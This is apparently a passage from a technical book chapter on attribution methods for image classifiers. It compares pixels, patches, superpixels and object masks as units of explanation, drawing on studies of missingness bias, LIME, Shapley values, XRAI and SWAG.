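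Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested what difference this makes in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They use *missingness bias* to mean the distortion that arises when a classifier responds to the fill instead of the remaining image. They took 10,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and removed 16-by-16-pixel patches in random order, from most to least salient, or from least to most. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size.

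ResNet-50's predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture by the time a quarter of the image was blacked out. With half blacked out at random, they drifted towards a few categories that resemble the masking pattern, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. ViT-S's predictions usually stayed the same or moved to a related category.

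The bias carried over into LIME. Jain and colleagues explained each photograph with eight different fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, these patches overlapped hardly more than those from random explanations. Dropping tokens gives perfect agreement only because there is no colour to vary, so a second test is more informative. It removed the patches ranked highest by each of four explanations: the network's own, one from a twin trained from a different random start, one from the other type of network, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed predictions most often, followed by the twin's.

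The comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. Jain and colleagues partly separated the two by also blacking out patches for ViT-S. It was still much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens instead reduced the bias further, so both the network and the removal method mattered. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half their patches missing also removed most of its bias. The shape of the unit made less difference. ResNet-50 showed the bias with superpixels and with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though less with the largest patches.

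Dropping tokens only partly solves the problem. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) hid patches from transformers at the attention layers, which has the same effect as dropping their tokens. Predictions stayed close to the originals when less than a quarter of the patches were missing, but drifted beyond that unless the network had been trained on incomplete images. With that training, filling patches with zeros worked about as well as hiding their tokens. Shapley values depend on coalitions of every size, so the predictions for images with most patches missing matter too.

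The follow-up *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example of the bias in a medical transformer. A ViT correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan but classifies the scan as healthy once black patches cover irrelevant tissue, even though the tumour is still visible. The paper's correction leaves the network unchanged and applies a fitted linear map, $Wz + b$, to its raw class scores $z$. This reduced the bias on scans, text and tables, often by more than retraining or attention masking did.

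The paper concludes that the bias is often superficial, but it fits the map so that the output for an incomplete image matches the prediction for the complete one, even when the missing patches contained the tumour. This rewards the map for ignoring removals that should change the prediction. A linear map has little capacity to learn this, but the explanation still describes the classifier and the correction together.

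### Learning to predict Shapley values

Covert and colleagues used their masked transformers to make Shapley values for the 196 patches practical. Their method, ViT-Shapley, has three stages:

1. They fine-tune the classifier on images with random patches missing, so that it reproduces the original network's predictions as well as the remaining patches allow. The result supplies $v(S)$.
2. They train a second transformer, the explainer, to output a score $\phi_i$ for each patch and each class. Training draws random photographs and coalitions and minimises the squared error $\bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\bigr)^2$.
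3. They shift the scores so that they always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

The second stage trains one network, the explainer, to solve KernelSHAP's regression for all images instead of solving it separately for each one. Training needs no examples of correct Shapley values. Covert and colleagues prove that the average error of the scores approaches zero as the training loss approaches its minimum. In practice, a single pass through the explainer was as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 classifier evaluations.

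The method was compared with others on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, and on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
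| Plain gradient | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

Removing one patch at a time did only slightly better than chance on ImageNette deletion. Patches of a large object can replace one another, much as the pixels of the ear tag do, so using patches instead of pixels reduces the redundancy but doesn't eliminate it.

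ViT-Shapley leads most clearly on deletion, but the tests used the same fine-tuned classifier that defined its Shapley values, which may favour it. When Covert and colleagues retrained classifiers on images with the top-ranked patches deleted, several other methods did better. They attribute this to the shape and position of the deleted area, which can reveal the class. When they withheld position information, ViT-Shapley regained the lead for small deletions. Every method in the table scored patches, so the results cannot show that a patch grid was the right choice.

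### Where the grid lines fall

A fixed grid divides an image without regard to object boundaries. *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) argues that the resulting tokens mix visual concepts arbitrarily, such as part of a cow's ear with the sky behind it. A single score for such a patch doesn't show how much the ear and the sky each contributed.

The position of the grid lines is arbitrary too. If the ear tag fills one patch exactly, that patch gets a Shapley value of 0.4 (ignoring everything else in the picture). If the grid moves eight pixels right and eight down, the tag falls across four patches, with 64 of its pixels in each, and each patch gets 0.1. A patch of grass worth 0.15 would rank below the tag on the first grid and above all four pieces on the second. The shift distorts the scores even more when patches are removed one at a time. The tag's score then drops from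 0.4 to zero, because any three pieces keep the tag above its threshold.

The grid is easier to justify for a vision transformer, because the network itself divides the image that way. Units that do not match the grid are hard to remove cleanly. Jain and colleagues had to drop every token that a superpixel touched, which removed more of the image than they intended. But the grid matches only how the network divides its input, and later layers can still combine four tokens to represent one ear tag.

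Large patches also obscure small pieces of evidence. On a grid of 56-pixel squares, the ear tag would cover 256 of a patch's 3,136 pixels, or about 8%, but a heatmap would colour the whole patch. If the rest of the patch lowered the score for "cow", the patch's attribution could be near zero even if the tag raised it.

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used attribution methods, computes its scores on a coarse grid, although its heatmaps look smooth. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up and keeps the positive part. In ResNet-50, this layer has 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 image. Interpolating these 49 scores to the size of the image makes the heatmap look more precise than it is. Each score also depends on an area much larger than the square it colours, because earlier layers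 have already mixed information from neighbouring regions.

Grad-CAM did poorly in the table above and in a newer test. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 17 kinds of attribution map on a detector for AI-generated photographs. A map passed if deleting the regions it highlighted changed the detector's score more than deleting random regions did. Twelve maps passed on locally edited photographs and eight on fully generated ones, and removal-based methods did best. No variant of Grad-CAM passed on either. However, the traces of a generator may be spread over the whole frame, so a coarse map could do better at locating an object such as a cow.

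### Tokens that follow the image

If a transformer's tokens are to serve as units of explanation, one option is to change the tokens. In *A Spitting Image*, Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues (2024) built SPiT, a transformer whose tokens are superpixels. SPiT merges similar neighbouring pixels into connected regions that partition the image, stretches each region to a standard square with its surroundings masked out, and adds information about the region's position, shape and texture. For comparison, they trained one transformer on square patches and another on random irregular cells. The random cells help separate the benefit of fitting tokens to the image's content from the effect of simply not using squares.

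They then traced how attention carries information from the tokens to the prediction and compared the resulting scores with LIME's. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the class score after removing the top-ranked regions. On this measure, the attention scores beat LIME for the superpixel model but lost to it for the models with square and random cells, so irregular shapes alone did not help. On sufficiency, which measures whether the top-ranked regions alone are enough for the prediction, LIME remained ahead even for the superpixel model, though by less than for the square one. Because the three networks were trained separately, the result favours building classifiers with superpixel tokens but does not show that superpixels best explain a classifier built on squares.

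*Beyond Patches* (2026), which applies superpixel tokens to clothing search, argues that stretching each superpixel into a square can distort the structure of objects. SPiT also could not learn better regions during training. Aasan, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues (2025) removed that limit in *Differentiable Hierarchical Visual Tokenization* with a tokeniser that trains together with the classifier. With fine-tuning, it can also replace the patch grid in an existing transformer. Trained from scratch on ImageNet, their larger model classified 83.2% of images correctly, against 81.9% for the same transformer with square patches. For the smaller model, the figures were almost equal, at 80.0% and 79.9%.

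The larger model processed about 39% fewer images per second at the usual resolution and used an average of 246 tokens per image, compared with 197 for the square grid (the patches plus one class token). Computing Shapley values over that many units still requires sampling or a learned explainer. Fitting the new tokeniser to a trained transformer also changes the transformer's weights, so a developer who needs to explain the original classifier must use its existing tokens or units defined outside the model.

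## Superpixels and the reduction in the number of units

Superpixels are a popular unit defined outside the model. Like pixels and patches, they partition the image, but they reduce tens of thousands of pixels to a few dozen or a few hundred regions. Mucsányi and colleagues write that superpixels reduce the number of features "without sacrificing soundness". They use "soundness" to mean whether an explanation gives the true causes of a prediction. The reduction is easy to verify, but whether superpixels preserve soundness depends on where the classifier's evidence lies within the regions.

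### How SLIC groups pixels

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2010), in *SLIC Superpixels*, introduced simple linear iterative clustering, or SLIC. It describes each pixel by five numbers: its position $(x, y)$ and its colour $(l, a, b)$ in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equally large to a person. SLIC then runs a local version of k-means, a standard clustering method:

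1. The user chooses the number of superpixels, $k$. For an image of $N$ pixels, the program places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$.
2. It moves each centre to the spot within the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels where the colours change least, so that no centre starts on an edge.
3. It assigns each pixel to the closest centre, but each centre can only claim pixels from an area of $2S$ by $2S$ around it.
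4. It moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the centres barely move.
5. It attaches any stray fragments to a neighbouring superpixel.

"Closest" in step 3 combines the colour distance $d_c$ with the distance in pixels $d_s$:

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

$m$ is the *compactness*, which sets how much position counts relative to colour. With 50 superpixels on a 224 by 224 image, the centres are about 32 pixels apart. Suppose a pixel at the edge of the cow lies 20 pixels from a centre on the cow and 12 pixels from a centre on the grass. Its colour differs by 5 from the cow centre and by 30 from the grass centre. With $m = 10$, the combined distances are 8.0 to the cow centre and 30.2 to the grass centre, so the pixel joins the cow. With $m = 100$, they are 62.7 and 48.0, so the pixel joins the grass despite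 its colour.

As $m$ grows further, colour matters less and the superpixels approach grid squares, so square patches are roughly a limiting case of SLIC. Values of 10 and 20 are common in attribution work. *Superpixels and Polygons* (2017) describes a version that replaces the compactness setting with the largest colour distance within a superpixel.

### Quickshift and Felzenszwalb's method

Quickshift, LIME's default, also treats pixels as points in the five-dimensional space of colour and position, but it has no grid of centres. It estimates how densely other pixels surround each point, then links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser area. The links lead to local peaks of density, and all pixels that lead to the same peak form a superpixel. The user sets the width of the neighbourhood used to estimate density and the maximum length of a link, which affect the size of the superpixels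 but don't fix their number.

Felzenszwalb's method, which Pedro Felzenszwalb developed with Daniel Huttenlocher, starts with every pixel as its own region. It goes through the pairs of neighbouring pixels from the most similar to the least similar and considers merging the regions they belong to. It merges regions $A$ and $B$ if

$$w(A,B) \le \min\left(I(A) + \frac{\kappa}{|A|},\; I(B) + \frac{\kappa}{|B|}\right)$$

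Here $w(A,B)$ is the smallest difference between neighbouring pixels across the boundary, $I(A)$ measures the variation already inside $A$, and $|A|$ is the number of pixels in $A$. The scale $\kappa$ makes small regions easy to merge. With $\kappa = 100$, the allowance $\kappa/|A|$ is 100 for a single pixel but only 0.1 for a region of 1,000 pixels. Because $w$ is the smallest difference along the boundary, one blurred spot can be enough to merge a cow's leg with the brown earth behind it.

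Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, point out that this method gives no direct control over the size or number of regions and usually produces very irregular ones. A smooth sky may become one huge region while a cow's face breaks into many small ones. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide to a software version of LIME, says the regions tend to be close to human perception, but a poor choice of scale can produce an unintelligible maze of regions.

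Unequal region sizes also affect the weights LIME gives to altered copies of the image. By default, the software measures how far a copy is from the original by the number of hidden superpixels, regardless of size, so hiding the whole sky can count as the same amount of change as hiding an ear tag. For Felzenszwalb's method, VisuaLIME therefore recommends computing the distance between the images themselves.

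### How much computation superpixels save

| Units of a 224 by 224 image | Number of units | Coalitions | Classifier runs per random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50,176 | about $10^{15{,}104}$ | 50,176 |
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | about $10^{59}$ | 196 |
| Superpixels | 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 50 |

Fifty superpixels are still too many for exact Shapley values. At 1,000 classifier runs per second, testing all $2^{50}$ coalitions would take about 36,000 years. In practice, larger units reduce the computation needed to estimate Shapley values by sampling, because each random order of the units takes fewer runs and a stable estimate may need fewer orders.

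The ear tag, which adds 0.4 to the score for "cow" once half its pixels are visible, shows both effects. With single pixels, it took 25,500 orders, or about 1.3 billion runs, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the true value. If the tag is split equally among four patches, the second of the four to appear raises the score by 0.4. Each patch comes second in a quarter of all orders, so the same precision takes 300 orders, or about 59,000 runs. If one superpixel contains the whole tag and nothing else that affects the score, it raises the score by 0.4 in every order, so a single order of 50 runs gives the exact answer.

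Real classifiers respond to combinations of regions, so one order is rarely enough. *What does LIME really see in images?*, by Damien Garreau and Dina Mardaoui, gives an upper bound on the number of altered copies of an image that LIME needs to estimate its coefficients within a chosen error. The bound grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so going from 50 units to 196 multiplies it by more than 14,000. But it is far too loose to be a practical estimate, because with LIME's default settings one constant in the bound exceeds $10^{27}$, while the software uses 1,000 copies.

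Sampling can still take a lot of computation with superpixels. In *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026) used SLIC to divide a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions. They drew 50,000 random orders of the regions to estimate Shapley values and the contribution of every pair of regions. On a supercomputer, 1,000 orders took about an hour. Most of that time went to the pairs, because including them raises the number of model runs per order from 247 to tens of thousands.

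### When a superpixel hides evidence

Mucsányi and colleagues state their claim about soundness in a definition and do not argue for it. Elsewhere in the book they write that no attribution method much simpler than the network can be perfectly sound. The claim can therefore mean at most that using superpixels loses no soundness beyond what the attribution method already loses.

This is true when the pixels of a region act together. No single pixel of the ear tag has an effect worth reporting, and one score of 0.4 for the tag is more informative than 256 scores of 0.0016. But a colour-based algorithm groups pixels without information about which ones the classifier uses together, so its regions can be wrong in several ways.

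Positive and negative evidence within a superpixel can cancel, as it can in a residual unit. Suppose a brown horse stands partly behind a brown cow, and one superpixel covers part of the cow's flank and part of the horse's muzzle. The flank raises the score for "cow" by 0.3, the muzzle lowers it by 0.3, and the effects are additive. The superpixel then gets a Shapley value of zero, the same as a piece of empty sky. Sampling more orders would not help, because the program never hides the flank without the muzzle. If the flank and muzzle interact, the superpixel's score may also differ from the sum of their separate scores, because merging them removes every coalition in which only one is visible.

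SLIC, Quickshift and Felzenszwalb's method do not recognise objects, so they cannot guarantee that all the pixels in a superpixel belong to the same object. This case can therefore occur, even though the textbook seems to rule it out by defining superpixels as pixels that very confidently belong to the same object. Cancellation can also happen within one object, for example if a cow's muzzle counts for "cow" and an unusual marking beside it counts against it.

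The evidence can also be much thinner than the superpixel that contains it, such as a fence wire two pixels wide. The heatmap then colours the whole superpixel, just as it colours the whole of a large patch that contains the ear tag.

Superpixels can also break up textures. A classifier may recognise a zebra by its alternating black and white stripes, but a colour-based algorithm tends to put the black and white stripes in separate regions, none of which contains the pattern. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists zebra stripes among the cases in which LIME fails, along with noisy images and partly covered objects. Noise can make the superpixels very unequal in size and so change the areas that LIME highlights. The paper proposes letting a person draw the regions by hand. DSEG-LIME, another variant, replaces superpixels with regions from a trained segmentation model.

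### What LIME's superpixel scores measure

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of altered copies grows. The general formula is long, but if all copies have nearly equal weight it reduces to

$$\beta_j = 2\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)$$

where $f(x)$ is the class score of a random altered copy and $z_j = 1$ means that superpixel $j$ is visible. In the photograph of the cow on grass, the mean score is 0.775 over copies that show the cow and 0.4625 over all four copies. Twice the difference is 0.625, the same coefficient as before.

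They then tested the formula on simple models whose correct explanation is known. One is a shape detector, which outputs 1 if all the pixels in a given shape are lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets 1 and the others get 0. If it crosses $p$ superpixels, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, however little of the shape it contains. A fence wire that crosses five superpixels would give each about 1/16, for a total of about 5/16. Shapley values would be 1/5 each and sum to 1.

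For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value $\xi_u$ by a fixed coefficient $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, the answer is exact whatever the weights:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$$

Here $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$ and $\bar\xi_u$ is the fill. Each pixel contributes its coefficient times the amount by which the fill changes it, and the superpixel's score is the sum. LIME therefore gives the correct total for the region, but contributions of +0.3 and −0.3 within it cancel.

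LIME's default fill, the average colour of each superpixel, also causes a problem. If a region has one uniform colour, the fill equals the original, so every term in the formula is zero and so is the score, however large the coefficients. For example, an evenly yellow ear tag that forms its own superpixel would stay yellow when "removed". The better an algorithm is at finding regions of uniform colour, the less this fill removes. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important superpixel may get a coefficient near zero if the fill resembles it. A fixed fill such as grey avoids this in most regions but risks the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues measured.

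A neural network is not linear, but one can approximate it by a linear model between the filled image and the original. Garreau and Mardaoui did this with the average gradient $g_u$ along the straight line between the two:

$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} (\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)\, g_u$$

Each term is the Integrated Gradients score of a pixel, with the fill as the baseline. So if the approximation is good, LIME's score for a superpixel should be close to the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores.

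To check, they compared the five highest-scoring superpixels under each method on 1,000 images per dataset. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, the index was 0.99 for a small network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with 12 layers. On full-sized photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, so roughly two or three of the five superpixels matched. Random choice would give about 0.05.

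The sum needs only 20 gradient computations, compared with 1,000 runs of the classifier for LIME. But the two methods' scores differed considerably even when their rankings overlapped, and for large networks the rankings often disagreed too. The method also fails for models such as random forests, whose gradient is zero everywhere. Adding up pixel scores is therefore a rough substitute for hiding a region, and it works less well for large networks, which people most want to explain.

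### How the segmentation algorithm changes the result

Schallner and colleagues varied only the superpixel algorithm, keeping the classifier and images the same. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in photographs of blood cells, and it classified 96% of test images correctly. They then selected 85 correctly classified cells, each with a single visible sign of infection. They had a person mark the relevant area in each cell and compared this area with LIME's highest-scoring superpixel. Besides the three algorithms above, they tested Compact-Watershed, which grows regions outwards from chosen starting points and favours compact shapes.

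| Algorithm | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The choice of segmentation clearly affects what LIME highlights, but the ranking of algorithms deserves less weight. Schallner and colleagues tuned every method except the default Quickshift to maximise the same Jaccard index they used to compare them. Tuning Quickshift raised its score by 0.37, while the tuned methods differ by at most 0.12, so the settings mattered more than the algorithm. Values near 0.98 are also surprisingly high for the overlap between a superpixel and a hand-drawn outline. They would be easy to reach if pixels outside both areas counted as matches, but a strict Jaccard index excludes those pixels.

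The comparison also measures agreement with a person, not faithfulness. If the network had relied on a stain elsewhere in the cell, a faithful explanation would have scored badly. A large superpixel containing the whole parasite also scores badly, even if the network used the parasite. Schallner and colleagues caution that Compact-Watershed may do worse than Felzenszwalb's method on large, uneven features.

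Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, tested superpixels against pixels by asking which could preserve a prediction with less of the image. Their method turns an attribution map into a set of pixels to keep:

1. For each image in a calibration set, the program finds the highest threshold at which the pixels scoring above it are enough, by themselves, to reproduce the classifier's prediction. A fixed baseline value replaces the other pixels.
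2. From these thresholds it picks one low enough for a chosen share of the calibration images, such as 95%.
3. For a new image, it keeps every pixel that scores above that threshold.

The superpixel version keeps a whole region if it contains enough high-scoring pixels. Alkhatib and Lowry used SLIC with 50 segments and a compactness of 10. They tested both versions on ResNet-50 classifiers with several attribution methods, including FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict Shapley values. The results below are for FastSHAP with a 95% target. *Size* is the average share of the image kept, and *preserved* is the share of test images whose prediction stayed the same.

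| Dataset | Pixel size | Pixel preserved | Superpixel size | Superpixel preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten animals | 30% | 87% | 24% | 93% |
| Dogs and cats | 19% | 89% | 36% | 95% |
| Imagenette | 37% | 85% | 37% | 96% |
| Flowers | 99.6% | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| Pets | 82% | 88% | 57% | 91% |

(A sixth dataset, of playing cards, is missing here because the paper gives conflicting figures for it.)

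Superpixels came closer to the target on four of the five datasets, and the pixel version met it on flowers only by keeping almost the entire image. But the paper's conclusion that superpixels consistently do better on both size and fidelity is too strong, because the pixel sets for dogs and cats were about half as large as the superpixel sets. With an 85% target on Imagenette, the pixel sets covered 11% of the image but preserved only 78% of predictions, while the superpixel sets covered 23% and preserved 90%.

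Both versions can miss the target because the method assumes that keeping more of an image than necessary is harmless, but extra pixels can change the prediction again, for instance by revealing part of another object. Scattered pixels on a blank background also look unlike anything in the training data. Some of the superpixels' advantage may therefore come from the network handling solid regions better, rather than from the regions matching the evidence it uses.

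### Building region scores from pixel scores

The conformal method uses superpixels to select pixels. XRAI and SWAG use them to combine pixel scores into region scores, so they avoid running the classifier on many altered copies of the image.

Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, argue that region totals are more reliable than the pixel scores behind them. They constructed functions of two pixels that peak when both have a certain brightness, with random lower values elsewhere. Near the peak both pixels matter equally, yet Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them zero, because its score also depends on how the function behaves far from the image. The two scores still added up to the correct total. XRAI builds on this:

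1. It computes Integrated Gradients from a black baseline and from a white one and combines them. A dark pixel then differs from at least one baseline, which fixes the problem of black objects that receive no attribution.
2. It runs Felzenszwalb's method at six different scales, so that the result does not depend on one setting, and expands each region by five pixels to take in its edges.
3. Starting from an empty mask $M$, it adds the region $s$ with the highest attribution per pixel among the pixels not yet covered:

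$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

4. It repeats this until the mask fills the image or no regions remain. The order in which regions enter the mask is their ranking.

The candidate regions overlap heavily, since the six segmentations together cover the image six times over. But this formula counts only the new pixels each region contributes, so the pieces that enter the mask do not overlap. (The published results use a variant that scores the enlarged mask as a whole.)

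In a photograph of a balloon, XRAI dropped areas with high scores at individual pixels because the scores summed to almost zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues treat this as an advantage, and it is one if the pixel scores are noise. But summing also removes the cow's flank and the horse's muzzle, whose effects are real, because it does not distinguish noise from opposing evidence.

To evaluate XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues started from a blurred image and sharpened the highest-ranked areas while recording the class score. On ResNet-50, the area under the curve was 0.749 for XRAI, 0.760 for Grad-CAM and 0.575 for Integrated Gradients with the same two baselines. On Inception, the figures were 0.720, 0.703 and 0.601. Regions clearly helped Integrated Gradients, but XRAI and Grad-CAM were almost tied. The researchers measured progress by the image's compressed file size instead of the number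 of sharpened pixels, because they thought that counting pixels would penalise connected regions. That choice affects the comparison with pixel methods.

*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain predictions about which parts of a phone screen people would see as tappable. It warns that summarising by region may leave out important details, and that XRAI's raw values are not comparable across images.

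*SWAG* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues) uses a simpler rule. It computes a gradient map with guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, and averages the map's absolute values over each SLIC superpixel. This takes one forward and one backward pass, or 0.18 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with about 5 seconds for LIME and 31 for XRAI. Absolute values cannot cancel, so a region containing the flank and the muzzle could rank high. However, the resulting score has no sign, so it does not show whether a region raised or lowered the class score.

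Hartley and colleagues also changed how the superpixels are formed. They added each pixel's gradient score to SLIC's distance formula, or used it in place of colour, so that boundaries would separate important pixels from unimportant ones. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Superpixels built from | SWAG | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and position | 0.119 | 0.126 |
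| Colour, gradient and position | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| Gradient and position | 0.095 | 0.099 |

LIME with its default Quickshift scored 0.125, so switching to ordinary SLIC made no real difference, but using gradients did. This supports the concern that colour edges do not always follow the classifier's evidence. Using gradients also makes the units depend on the class. The cow and the horse would each have a separate partition of the same photograph, so a developer could no longer compare the two classes region by region. If the gradient is misleadingly flat, as it is at the ear tag, the boundaries will miss the evidence too.

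The original pixel map scored 0.074 on deletion, better than any of the superpixel versions (lower is better on both tests here). Deletion favours precise maps, and pooling lost precision. When Hartley and colleagues retrained the network after removing the top-ranked pixels, pooling improved the ranking. Ordinary SWAG scored 0.173 on a dataset of bird species and 0.320 on dog breeds, compared with 0.231 and 0.435 for the pixel map.

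### Choosing the number of segments

SLIC requires the user to specify the number of segments, and the other algorithms have settings that affect it indirectly. Published choices vary. Garreau and Mardaoui got about 60 regions per photograph from Quickshift, Alkhatib and Lowry asked for 50, Czarnecki and colleagues used 247, and Hartley and colleagues recommend starting with 300. In the tests behind that recommendation, adding superpixels kept improving the deletion score, but beyond 200 to 300 the maps became worse at locating the object.

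If there are too few segments, unrelated evidence ends up in the same region. At 50 segments, the average superpixel has about 1,000 pixels, and the ear tag would fill only a quarter of it. If there are too many, a single piece of evidence is split across regions. At 300 segments, the average superpixel has 167 pixels, too few to hold the tag, so several superpixels would probably share its 0.4, as the four patches did on the shifted grid.

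More segments can also make LIME's scores too small to measure. If a classifier needs ten superpixels to be visible together, the coefficient for each is about 1/512. Only about one in 1,024 randomly masked copies of the image shows all ten, so LIME's usual 1,000 copies would contain roughly one such copy.

Fine segmentations also produce repetitive explanations. In the bear photograph, seven of the ten regions with the highest Shapley values were on the animal's shoulders. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed a selection rule that favours regions with less joint effect. It reduced the joint effects among the selected regions by 67% and their total Shapley value by 27%. This makes the list more varied, but the regions are still fragments.

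VisuaLIME recommends trying several methods on representative images and adjusting the settings until they work. This is a reasonable way to avoid obviously bad regions, but it is risky if the developer stops when the explanation looks right, because the settings then reflect the expectation that the explanation was supposed to test. It is safer to fix the settings before looking at any scores, then check whether the main regions keep their rank at a coarser and a finer setting.

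No superpixel setting will reliably give the cow a single score. The cow fills 30% of the photograph, so 50 superpixels of similar size would cut it into about 15 pieces, and far fewer would probably merge parts of it with the grass.

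## Object masks and the loss of background evidence

An instance mask covers one object, so a cow gets a single attribution score however many colours its hide has. A photograph of two cows and a dog has three masks. Exact Shapley values for three units take eight runs of the classifier, whereas 50 superpixels are far too many for exact calculation. The result is also easy to put into words. For example, the left-hand cow raised the score for "cow" by 0.5 and the dog lowered it by 0.1.

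With masks, the developer also doesn't have to choose a region size. Sun and colleagues, who built their method Explain Any Concept (EAC) on masks, note that the right superpixel size is often hard to find.

### Why the grass has no mask

Computer vision researchers divide a scene into *things*, which are countable objects such as cows and cars, and *stuff*, which is uncountable background such as grass, snow, sky and road. An instance segmenter outputs a category and a mask for each thing it detects, so each cow in a herd gets its own mask. It never learns to outline stuff such as grass, which has no individual objects to separate.

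Even a perfect instance segmenter would not close this gap. It would trace every cow to the pixel but leave the field unmarked, and it would skip any object outside its vocabulary. COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday scenes, has 80 object categories, which include cows and cars but not fences or ear tags. All the unmarked pixels end up in the remainder and get no score.

### Classifiers that use the background

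The best-known example of background evidence comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The classifier had mislabeled two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After LIME highlighted the superpixels behind each prediction, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

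LIME could highlight the snow because superpixels cover the whole image. Suppose the only unit had been a mask of the dog. In an invented example, the classifier gives the husky photograph a "wolf" score of 0.90, the snow alone 0.85, the dog alone 0.10 and a blank canvas 0.05. Adding the dog raises the score by 0.05 whether the snow is visible or hidden, so the dog's attribution is 0.05. Many heatmaps scale their colours to the largest attribution in the image, and some methods display only the top-ranked mask. Either would make the dog look like the explanation, though a careful developer might notice how small its attribution is and look elsewhere. If the snow were a second unit, it would get 0.80 and the dog would still get 0.05.

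Ribeiro and colleagues built their classifier to fail, so their example doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) examined that question in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified around 40% to 50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 88% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find a background that made an ordinarily trained network misclassify an object it could otherwise recognise. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background, so these figures may overstate how much newer models rely on it.

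Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, list further cases from the literature, including animal classifiers that relied on water and a classifier that relied on source tags in the photographs. They also looked for background effects in two networks trained on ImageNet. They started with image regions that most of five annotators had judged not to be part of the main object. They found 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for the transformer ViT-B/16 that raised the class score when little else was visible and lowered it when much of the image was visible. An instance segmenter could mask some of these regions, such as a flag on a flagpole, but not others, such as fire on a stove. Because they selected regions for this pattern, the counts show that it occurs but don't measure how common it is. Both architectures are also several years old, so the experiment is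 weak evidence about the strongest classifiers of 2026.

### What Segment Anything produces

Segment Anything, or SAM, which Meta released in 2023, can mask some stuff as well as things. It has no list of categories: given a point in the image, it outlines whatever region seems to belong with that point, which could be a cow, its ear or the field behind it. To collect masks for a whole image, the software follows a procedure set out in the example notebook *Automatically generating object masks with SAM*:

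1. It lays a grid of points over the image and uses each point as a separate prompt.
2. SAM can return several masks for each point, since a point on a cow's ear could mean the ear, the head or the whole animal.
3. The software discards masks of low quality.
4. It removes duplicates by non-maximal suppression, which keeps the better of two masks that coincide too closely.

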